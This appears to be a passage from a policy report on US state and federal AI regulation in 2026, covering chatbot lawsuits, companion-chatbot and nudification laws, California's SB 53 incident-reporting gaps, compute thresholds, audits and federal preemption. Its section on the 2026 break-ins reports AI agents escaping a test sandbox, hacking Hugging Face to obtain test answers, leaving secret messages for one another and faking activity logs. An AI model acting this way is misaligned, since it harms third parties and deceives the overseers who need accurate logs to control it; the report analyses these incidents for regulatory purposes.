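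The states' best argument is probably that OpenAI misled parents. If OpenAI's own tests showed that safeguards failed in long conversations while it publicly called the product safe for teenagers, a court could find deception without deciding what caused any particular death. Proving that ChatGPT caused a death would be harder, because people in crisis usually have other troubles too.

Companies may argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to accept that argument at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her son's suicide. She let most of the claims proceed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question in that case.

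### Laws on companion chatbots

Some state legislatures have regulated companion chatbots without waiting for the courts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots designed to meet a person's social needs. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has similar requirements on disclosure and suicide, but leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

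A 2025 Utah law limits what mental-health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. Illinois went further that year and banned companies from offering therapy by AI, on the grounds that therapy is a licensed profession.

These laws are easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe, because an investigator can open an account, pose as a child and see whether the reminder appears. The laws are less able to prevent subtler harm. For example, a chatbot can display every required notice and still encourage a lonely teenager to withdraw from friends.

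### Minnesota's nudification ban and xAI's challenge

A Minnesota law, HF 1606, restricts what AI tools can produce. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue. The law passed by a vote of 197 to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 already makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request, while Minnesota's law aims to prevent people from making them.

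Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and its image generator, sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and is far too broad. According to Fortune (2026), xAI objects that the ban applies even when the person in the picture consented or made the image, that the law makes no exception for a company that tried in good faith to prevent abuse, and that its definition of "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public.

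The objection about consent is the most serious. An adult who alters a photo of herself harms nobody, and a narrower law could allow it. Minnesota could reply that an image generator has no reliable way to tell whose photo a user has uploaded, so an exception for consent would be easy to abuse. The courts have not yet decided which side is right, because every ruling so far has concerned whether Minnesota may enforce the law while the case continues:

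- **July 31:** Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order. xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested to him that any harm was not immediate.
- **September 4:** Frank refused a preliminary injunction, mainly for the same reason. He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" in the state's favor, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.
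- **September 9:** Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported that Frank had also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal.
- **October 2:** the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals granted the injunction that Frank had refused, putting the law on hold, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

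Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later (MPR News (2026)). The appeals court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to a CBS Minnesota report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is unclear whether the judges thought the law was probably unconstitutional. The same court does not suspend every state law on fake images. In February it refused to block a Minnesota law against deepfakes in elections (Reason, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026)).

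The ban had some effect before the court suspended it in September, as xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*). The case has divided state and federal officials, with the US Justice Department filing in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

### Where federal agencies have stepped back

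Other federal agencies have made changes similar to those at the FDA, the SEC, NHTSA and the banking agencies. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews, saying the order unduly burdened innovation.

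In most of these cases the underlying statute did not change. An employer that screens out older applicants with software can still be liable for age discrimination, even if the government publishes no advice about it. But without that advice, honest companies lose an explanation of what the law requires, and victims lose a document they could cite. The retreat has also been uneven. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use their companion chatbots.

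As agencies withdraw guidance, oversight depends more on state officials and private lawsuits. Both can punish harm, but lawsuits against other companies do little to help a company determine beforehand whether its own product is lawful.

### What sector regulators notice, and why they rarely see the model

Sector regulators are good at finding faults that only someone who knows the field would look for. Utah's office removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of drugs that Doctronic's system may renew. Butalbital can cause dependence, and flecainide, a heart drug, can be dangerous at the wrong dose or in the wrong patient. A general test of a language model would probably not show that these two renewals need more care than most. An insurance examiner knows which claim denials are suspicious, and a school district knows what a car must do when a school bus stops.

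Sector regulators have a much harder time learning about the model itself. A company that sells a medical chatbot may rent the underlying model from OpenAI or Google over the internet. The FDA can question the chatbot's maker, but the maker may not know what data the developer used, which dangerous behaviors it found in testing, or when it last changed the model. The developer has commercial reasons to keep this information secret and often has no duty to disclose it to the sector regulator.

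NHTSA can directly question the people who trained a driverless car's software when a company, such as Waymo, both builds the driving system and operates the vehicles. The Bank Service Company Act lets banking regulators examine outside firms that perform certain services for banks, which could include an AI supplier. Insurance commissioners more often have to rely on whatever audit rights the insurer negotiated with its AI supplier, and a small insurer has little bargaining power with a leading developer.

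The FDA has proposed letting developers of general-purpose models place confidential "master files" with the agency, which would consult them when it reviewed a device built on the model. This would give the agency information that a device maker cannot supply. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to the way a maker of gel capsules can show the FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company that buys the capsules. But filing would be voluntary, and medical devices are a small part of a frontier developer's business, so a developer might decline. The device maker would then have to test the model from the outside and repeat the tests whenever the developer changed it.

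## Which risks fall outside these rules?

Several of the AI accidents that most alarmed officials in 2026 fell outside the states' reporting duties. State law rarely requires a developer to report an accident that injures nobody, and it exempts models that took 10^26 or fewer operations to train, even if they are among the best available. It also gives officials little information about models that developers use only internally, and almost no control over powerful models that foreign companies publish for anyone to download. Where a duty does apply, officials usually have to trust the developer's own account.

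### The break-ins of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

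OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

More details came out in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, published an investigation conducted with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

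Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to the Indian Express. Reuters also tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

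In July, KQED warned that silence from other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, did not mean they had had no such incidents. Each of the two companies has since confirmed one. It is impossible to tell how many others have gone unreported, because the public has learned of these cases only from the developers, the victims and the press.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of event, and New York and Illinois copied the list. The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to fit into any of the four under the text of the law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

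The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it kills or injures someone. The agents were looking for test answers, and nobody was hurt. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The definition of catastrophic risk covers the agents' kind of conduct, since it includes both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. But the damage to Hugging Face was far below the law's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

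The third is loss of control of a frontier model. The law again requires death or injury, although most people would probably say that OpenAI had lost control of its agents. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the final bill, notes that late amendments added this condition to both loss of control and theft of weights. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had nothing to report.

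That leaves deception, the only event that can count before anyone is harmed. It has three conditions, and an incident must meet them all.

The model must first have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, were unsure whether the agents had done this. The agents might simply have used every available means of passing the test, and nobody had said publicly whether they tried to hide what they did. The faked logs that METR and Redwood found are much stronger evidence of deception. Anthropic's cases look different because the company's review found no attempt at concealment.

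The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. This exclusion covers tests meant to provoke a model into deceiving its developer. OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, so the exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion better fits a case from April, when a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. Mythos did so, then went beyond the request and found a way to the wider internet. A lawyer could still argue about whether the exclusion covers that last step.

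Finally, the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible damage somewhat, and that a break-in with limited harm falls far short of mass injury. But hundreds of agents had cooperated to attack a real company while hiding some of their activity from their developer, which looks like a small version of what the legislature was worried about. A developer could defend either answer in good faith, and under SB 53 the developer decides first.

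California's officials accepted the narrow reading. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office did not publicly change its position when METR and Redwood later published their evidence about the logs. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover every cyberattack linked to an AI company. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

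An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, and OpenAI published its own account. Members of Congress demanded key records but got little. California requires companies to disclose certain data breaches, so a company in Hugging Face's position may have to reveal that it was hacked, but the developer whose model did the hacking has no equivalent duty.

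Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the law doesn't require a developer to report anything until it knows whether its model was deceptive and whether the event points to a greater risk of catastrophe. Officials would need the report to answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and serious security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed.

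Reports could overwhelm a small state office. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first, with details later if officials want them, and periodic reports for less urgent events. That seems manageable, given how little SB 53 requires in an initial report. But a short notice would leave out most of what outsiders wanted to know about the July break-in, such as how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. Officials would need the power to ask follow-up questions. New York's DIGIT can write rules on this, but California's office cannot.

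### Models below the compute threshold

The duty to report applies only to frontier models, and whether a model counts as one depends on how the developer trained it. An accident can therefore meet the law's threshold for severity and still be exempt from reporting.

Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and then by six. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

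6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This model is 4% below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it is not a frontier model under any of the three state laws. If the developer trains it for 10% longer, its training compute rises to 1.056 × 10^26 operations and the model is covered, though the two versions might be almost impossible to tell apart in use.

SB 53 also counts later training, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by labeling some of the training as a separate stage. A company that stopped the first stage at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and then used another 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have trained a frontier model.

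Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, and that "in many cases they used considerably less". According to the clarification that backslashN relayed, his figure includes reinforcement learning, as California's count does, so most of the models are below the state's threshold.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations in training. If he is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer and has to publish a framework and report incidents involving those models. It would not have to report an identical incident involving one of its smaller models.

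Outsiders also have trouble checking which models are covered. Nesov, who estimates such figures in detail, previously guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. After Kaplan's disclosure, he revised his estimate to about 450 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) and around 60 training tokens per parameter. The formula then gives about 7.3 × 10^25 operations for the first stage of training. Both totals are guesses, but SB 53 would have covered the models at the first and probably not at the second. A regulator without access to the developer's records would have the same difficulty.

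Lawmakers could choose a different measure, such as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers set common limits based partly on this loss. Such limits would cover a model that had become more capable through better methods instead of more computing. However, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would not reflect improvements from that stage, which SB 53 counts in part. Testing what a model can do would be more direct, but somebody has to run the tests, and the developer has to allow them.

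### What happens inside the developer

One of the models involved in the July break-in was unreleased, and OpenAI had not finished testing it. Arnold and Llerena expect incidents involving unreleased models to become more common. Developers are usually the first to use their own best models, and they may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, especially when testing for the most dangerous things a model can do. If companies also use these models to speed up their research, their internal models could get further ahead of the ones they sell.

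SB 53's public reports are due when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines to exclude internal use and giving a model to another organization mainly for development or evaluation. The confidential summaries of internal risk cover some of this gap, but they normally arrive only every three months. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack in mid-July. The first warning and a break-in could both occur between two summaries.

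The state also requires a summary of "any assessment" without setting a minimum standard for the assessment itself. Arnold and Llerena argue that this rewards a company for looking less carefully, since a thorough assessment is more likely to reveal something embarrassing. A minimum standard would reduce that incentive, as would letting companies combine and anonymize some of their findings.

The rules do even less about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own more capable successors. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about controlling AI, developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address the risks of internal use, including a model's attempts to get around oversight. But it defines catastrophic risk in terms of harm from a single incident, and a gradual speed-up in research may involve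 no such incident. It also doesn't require a company to report how much of its research AI is doing.

Some of this information is disclosed voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators verify them.

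One outside assessment has already shown the limits of voluntary disclosure. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but kept the right to redact any nonpublic information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, and METR's reliance on the removed pages does not give any US regulator a right to see them.

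### Open-weight models from abroad

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them, and users can train away the safeguards. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that "countless" such models are already available and that many come from overseas. "We don't fully understand how these models behave or what risks they pose," he said.

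SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, with no exception for foreign companies. But to enforce it against one, the attorney general might have to sue a company with no office, staff or money in the United States. Even if he won, copies of the model would remain on thousands of computers. A foreign developer might also be exempt because its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

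American companies that adapt a foreign model will rarely be covered either. Suppose a Chinese developer trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a startup in San Francisco trains it a little more for legal work. The finished model is over SB 53's threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The startup has used a tiny fraction of it, so it has no duty under SB 53 to publish or report anything, even though nobody else in the state is responsible for the model.

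Sector regulators and attorneys general can still act against a bad product built on a foreign model, but they can do little against a criminal who downloads one to plan an attack. CAISI, which used to publish evaluations of Chinese models, has paused its public reports. A stricter duty on American developers wouldn't solve this problem, though it wouldn't make foreign models more dangerous.

### What state officials cannot see

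Developers send California their incident reports and internal-risk summaries through a secure portal on the web page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Someone then has to judge whether a developer's reasoning about, say, biological weapons makes sense. This is harder than receiving the documents, because people who can do it are scarce and expensive.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, gives a small indication of the competition between government and AI companies for experts. According to its contributor notes, one member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

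States also lack access to classified information. The federal government's benchmark for hacking ability is classified and its framework for testing models is secret, so a state official may have to assess a cyber risk without knowing what the National Security Agency has found in the same model. Arnold and Llerena think the federal government will inevitably take the lead when national security is at stake, since states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy.

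They therefore find it strange that some state laws make it hard to share what developers disclose about internal use. California's sharing clause does not mention the internal-use summaries, and officials there must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they share even an incident report. State officials in Sacramento could hold a warning about a model's behavior while the people best able to understand it are in Washington, and the reverse is at least as likely.

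States have little authority over federal uses of AI. California's SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If a frontier model failed in a military system, California might have no right to a report about it. There are sound constitutional and security reasons for these limits, but they mean that only federal institutions can oversee some of the most dangerous uses.

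### Reports that nobody verifies

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside auditors to check each year whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement was to take effect later to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Late amendments removed the audits, which would have begun in 2030, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

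Without audits, possible violations are often noticed only if outsiders spot them. The February 2026 complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Fortune reported that OpenAI's framework promised special safeguards against misbehavior by models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said the model had reached that level of risk and that OpenAI did not appear to have applied the safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and the Midas Project could not go into the company to check.

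State lawmakers are not much better informed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The investigation of the July break-in shows the value and limits of voluntary checking. METR and Redwood found out about the message board and the faked logs, which nobody outside OpenAI would otherwise have known about. But OpenAI limited them to 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A regulator would probably have started with OpenAI's "organizational failures", which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the investigation left out, though he praised the work.

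Some auditors also depend on the developers' cooperation. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they can keep working with them.

The Carnegie report, by Singer and colleagues, describes verification as the unfinished part of SB 53. The law relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence that public bodies are then supposed to check. The report concludes that California needs fuller information about serious incidents, a stronger system for evaluating models, and a response to recursive self-improvement. It adds that the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

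The law's defenders describe it as a first step. They argue that AI is changing so fast that early rules could turn out to be wrong, but that waiting could leave people exposed, so a law that produces evidence is a reasonable compromise. In 2026, however, the most useful evidence came from voluntary disclosures that the law did not require.

### California's audit laws and the governor's order

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to have an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

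SB 813 creates a system for the state to approve "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to examine AI models for safety risks. The state has until May 1, 2027 to set the approval criteria. A developer that volunteers for an examination gets some legal benefit, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company over harm from its AI. How much this helps depends on the judge, and a company that expects a bad result has a reason not to volunteer.

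From 2029, California's AB 1405 will require anyone who conducts AI audits to join a state registry and meet standards for independence and reporting. This should make favorable audits more credible, but the law doesn't require companies to hire an auditor. Until California passes a stronger law, the Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will be the only mandatory ones for frontier developers in the three states.

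Newsom went further on September 18, when he ordered agencies to carry out the two audit laws faster and to recommend new measures by mid-November. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that had worked together to defeat security measures and to apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. Newsom did not require a way to shut down dangerous models in the order, but he asked experts to consider one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains.

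The recommendations came out on November 18. Four outside experts advised on them, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the main proposals. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost, covers them in more detail.

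| | **California law in late 2026** | **November 2026 recommendations** |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety standards** | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards for all developers |
| **Outside testing** | Voluntary | Mandatory during training, development and deployment |
| **Choice of auditor** | The developer chooses | The state considers assigning auditors itself |
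| **Incident reports** | Four kinds of event, within 15 days | More kinds of event, with critical ones due within 48 hours |
| **Whistleblowers** | SB 53 protects risk staff | Protection extends to contractors and former employees |
| **Emergency shutdown** | No specific state power | Developers show they can shut models down, and the state can order it |
| **AI that builds AI** | No specific limit | Developers disclose the computing they use for it, and the state can cap it |

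Having the state assign auditors would most directly relieve the pressure Saurous described, because auditors would no longer need a company's goodwill to get more work. The state would have to know enough to choose auditors well. The experts also recommend licensing auditors, so that California could remove any that lost their independence or lacked the skills.

The longer list of reportable events matters more than the shorter deadline because, under the state's interpretation, OpenAI had no deadline to meet in July. The shutdown power also depends on better reporting, since officials cannot order a company to stop something they have not heard about. That power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, but in July Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion.

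The recommendations are not binding, but people who could put them into law support them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. Without waiting for a new law, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same week as the report to hold it legally responsible for its agents' attacks. A court could therefore decide whether a developer is liable for a break-in it did not have to report.

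### The bills of December 2026

Lawmakers introduced several bills when they returned to Sacramento on December 7. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines two of them, both co-sponsored by Bonta and his department.

AB 1, Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. It would place outside evaluators at frontier developers, strengthen enforcement, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The invented model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations would then be far above the threshold. Many of the Claude models that SB 53 now leaves out would also be above it, unless they used fewer than 10^25 operations. The lower threshold would also cover more models that are no longer at the frontier, as Kumar and Manning's forecast for the same European threshold suggests.

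State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is more aggressive. It would limit the share of computing power a developer can devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz supports both bills but expects serious objections to SB 27. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

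Even a popular bill may take a long time to have an effect. California laws usually take effect on the January 1 after they pass, so a bill from the 2027 session would normally apply from 2028. Lawmakers can speed this up by adding an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.

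## Can the president override state AI laws?

The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. A state law yields to the Constitution, an act of Congress, or an agency regulation authorized by Congress, and Congress has passed no general AI law for a state to contradict. In *Executive Order 14365* (2025), President Trump therefore instructs federal officials to sue states, withhold money from them, and look for conflicts with older federal laws, rather than declaring any state law void. A year later, federal pressure has helped end one state law, in Colorado, but no court is known to have accepted the order's legal arguments against a law on frontier AI.

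### What the order set in motion

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. In it, he complained that fifty sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, that some state laws push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. He singled out only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A draft that leaked in November had also criticized SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". Because the final text dropped that passage, Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, lowered an estimate of the odds that the administration would go after SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

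The order gave five jobs to five parts of the government:

| Instrument | Responsible body | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawsuits against states** | Justice Department | January 10, 2026 | Task force created January 9 |
| **List of "onerous" state laws** | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished in June; not known to have appeared since |
| **Conditions on broadband grants** | National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of Commerce | March 11, 2026 | States still waiting for guidance on September 30 |
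| **Federal disclosure standard** | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list | Dependent on the list |
| **Policy statement on deceptive AI** | FTC | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1; no final version known |

In June 2026, only the task force existed, according to a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), which favors free markets. The FTC's proposal is the main change since then.

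Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation for Congress, which can preempt state laws broadly. Under the order, the draft will not preempt state laws on child safety, data centers or states' own use of AI. Bullock points out that this exemption applies only to the draft. The Justice Department could still sue over a child-safety law, and Commerce could still call one onerous.

### The task force and the missing list

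The federal government can sue a state whose law conflicts with federal law. In 2012 it persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down most of the disputed parts of an Arizona immigration law, but it could rely on detailed federal immigration statutes. The AI Litigation Task Force has no comparable AI statute to cite. It has been told to argue that state laws burden interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are "otherwise unlawful".

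Creating a task force does not make any of these arguments stronger. Bullock observes that a company with high compliance costs and a plausible preemption claim could already have sued on its own, and at the end of 2025 he knew of no such suit against the best-known state AI laws. The WLF commentary adds that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and that the department will find it harder to sue alone than to join a company's case. One reason is that many objections to state AI laws concern free speech, such as a company's complaint that a state is making it speak, and the federal government has no First Amendment rights of its own to assert against a state.

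The department's two best-known interventions both supported suits that xAI had filed. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's case against Colorado. In August it filed a statement of interest in the Minnesota nudification case, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. Such a statement gives the judge the government's views without making the government a party. Neither case has produced a precedent the task force could use elsewhere, because Colorado replaced its law before a ruling and the appeals court that put Minnesota's ban on hold gave no reasons.

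In November the Justice Department set up another task force, this one to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that it will also be the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force.

Commerce needs little legal authority to publish its list, since any department can publish an opinion about state laws. The order cites a statute on the NTIA's functions. Because the list is only an opinion, a state on it would not have to change anything. But other parts of the order depend on the list. It would determine which laws are referred to the task force, which states lose broadband money, and when the FCC's 90-day period starts.

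Commerce's list must at least include laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The first category was written with Colorado in mind. California's SB 53 could fall only into the second, though Commerce could also list it simply for being too burdensome. Commerce has not published the list, so California does not officially know whether the administration objects to SB 53.

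### The Colorado case

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or age.

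Differential impact can occur without intent to discriminate. A hiring tool that never receives an applicant's race may still reject far more Black applicants than white ones if it gives weight to home addresses. Under SB 24-205, the tool's developer had to give employers documentation about its data, limits and risks. The employer had to run a risk-management program, assess the tool's effects every year and tell applicants it was using the tool. Rejected applicants were entitled to an explanation, a chance to correct wrong information and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Only the state attorney general could enforce these requirements.

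Colorado's law faced resistance within the state well before the federal government became involved. Governor Polis had reservations when he signed it. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature couldn't agree on a rewrite and postponed it to June 30, 2026. Polis, a Democrat, even supported broad federal preemption of state AI laws as a way to get rid of his own state's, according to Bullock.

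xAI sued on April 9, 2026. Its central complaint was that Colorado would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says to suit the state's views on fairness, which it called a violation of the First Amendment. On April 24 the Justice Department intervened, meaning that it became a party to the case, and made an argument of its own under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

That guarantee severely limits a state's power to treat people differently by race and, somewhat less strictly, by sex. The department reasoned that a company could avoid liability for unequal outcomes only by adjusting its system with race and sex in mind, and that Colorado was therefore in effect telling companies to discriminate. It also objected to an exemption for using AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. It argued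 that the state was forbidding some distinctions by race while permitting those the state favored.

The argument about unequal outcomes would affect more than AI laws. Federal employment law has restricted practices with an unjustified disparate impact since the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote the rule into statute in 1991. If the Constitution bars states from requiring companies to prevent unequal results, the federal rule is constitutionally doubtful too. Justice Antonin Scalia raised that possibility in 2009, but the Court has never adopted it. Colorado could also have argued that the word "unlawful" in its definition tied the duty to discrimination that other laws already banned.

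The exemption was easier to attack, because the Court has become much more hostile to racial preferences since it ended them in college admissions in 2023. Still, Colorado could fairly have replied that advertising a job more widely is different from choosing among applicants, and that a court could have struck out the exemption and kept the rest of the law.

Enforcement of Colorado's AI law stopped without a judge having to decide the legal challenge to it. Accounts differ on whether an agreement or a court order stopped enforcement, but the dates in the WLF commentary largely reconcile them. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed to pause enforcement on April 24, the day the Justice Department intervened, and a court order followed three days later. The commentary says the order "fully blocked" enforcement and counts it as the task force's first win. But that would be very early for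 a contested ruling on equal protection, and the state had already agreed to wait. The sequence suggests that the order made an agreed pause binding, and it does not show that the law was unconstitutional.

In May the legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the general duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool plays a part in an important decision, explain unfavorable results and offer a way to challenge them. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the revision makes existing federal and state civil rights laws the standard for judging bias.

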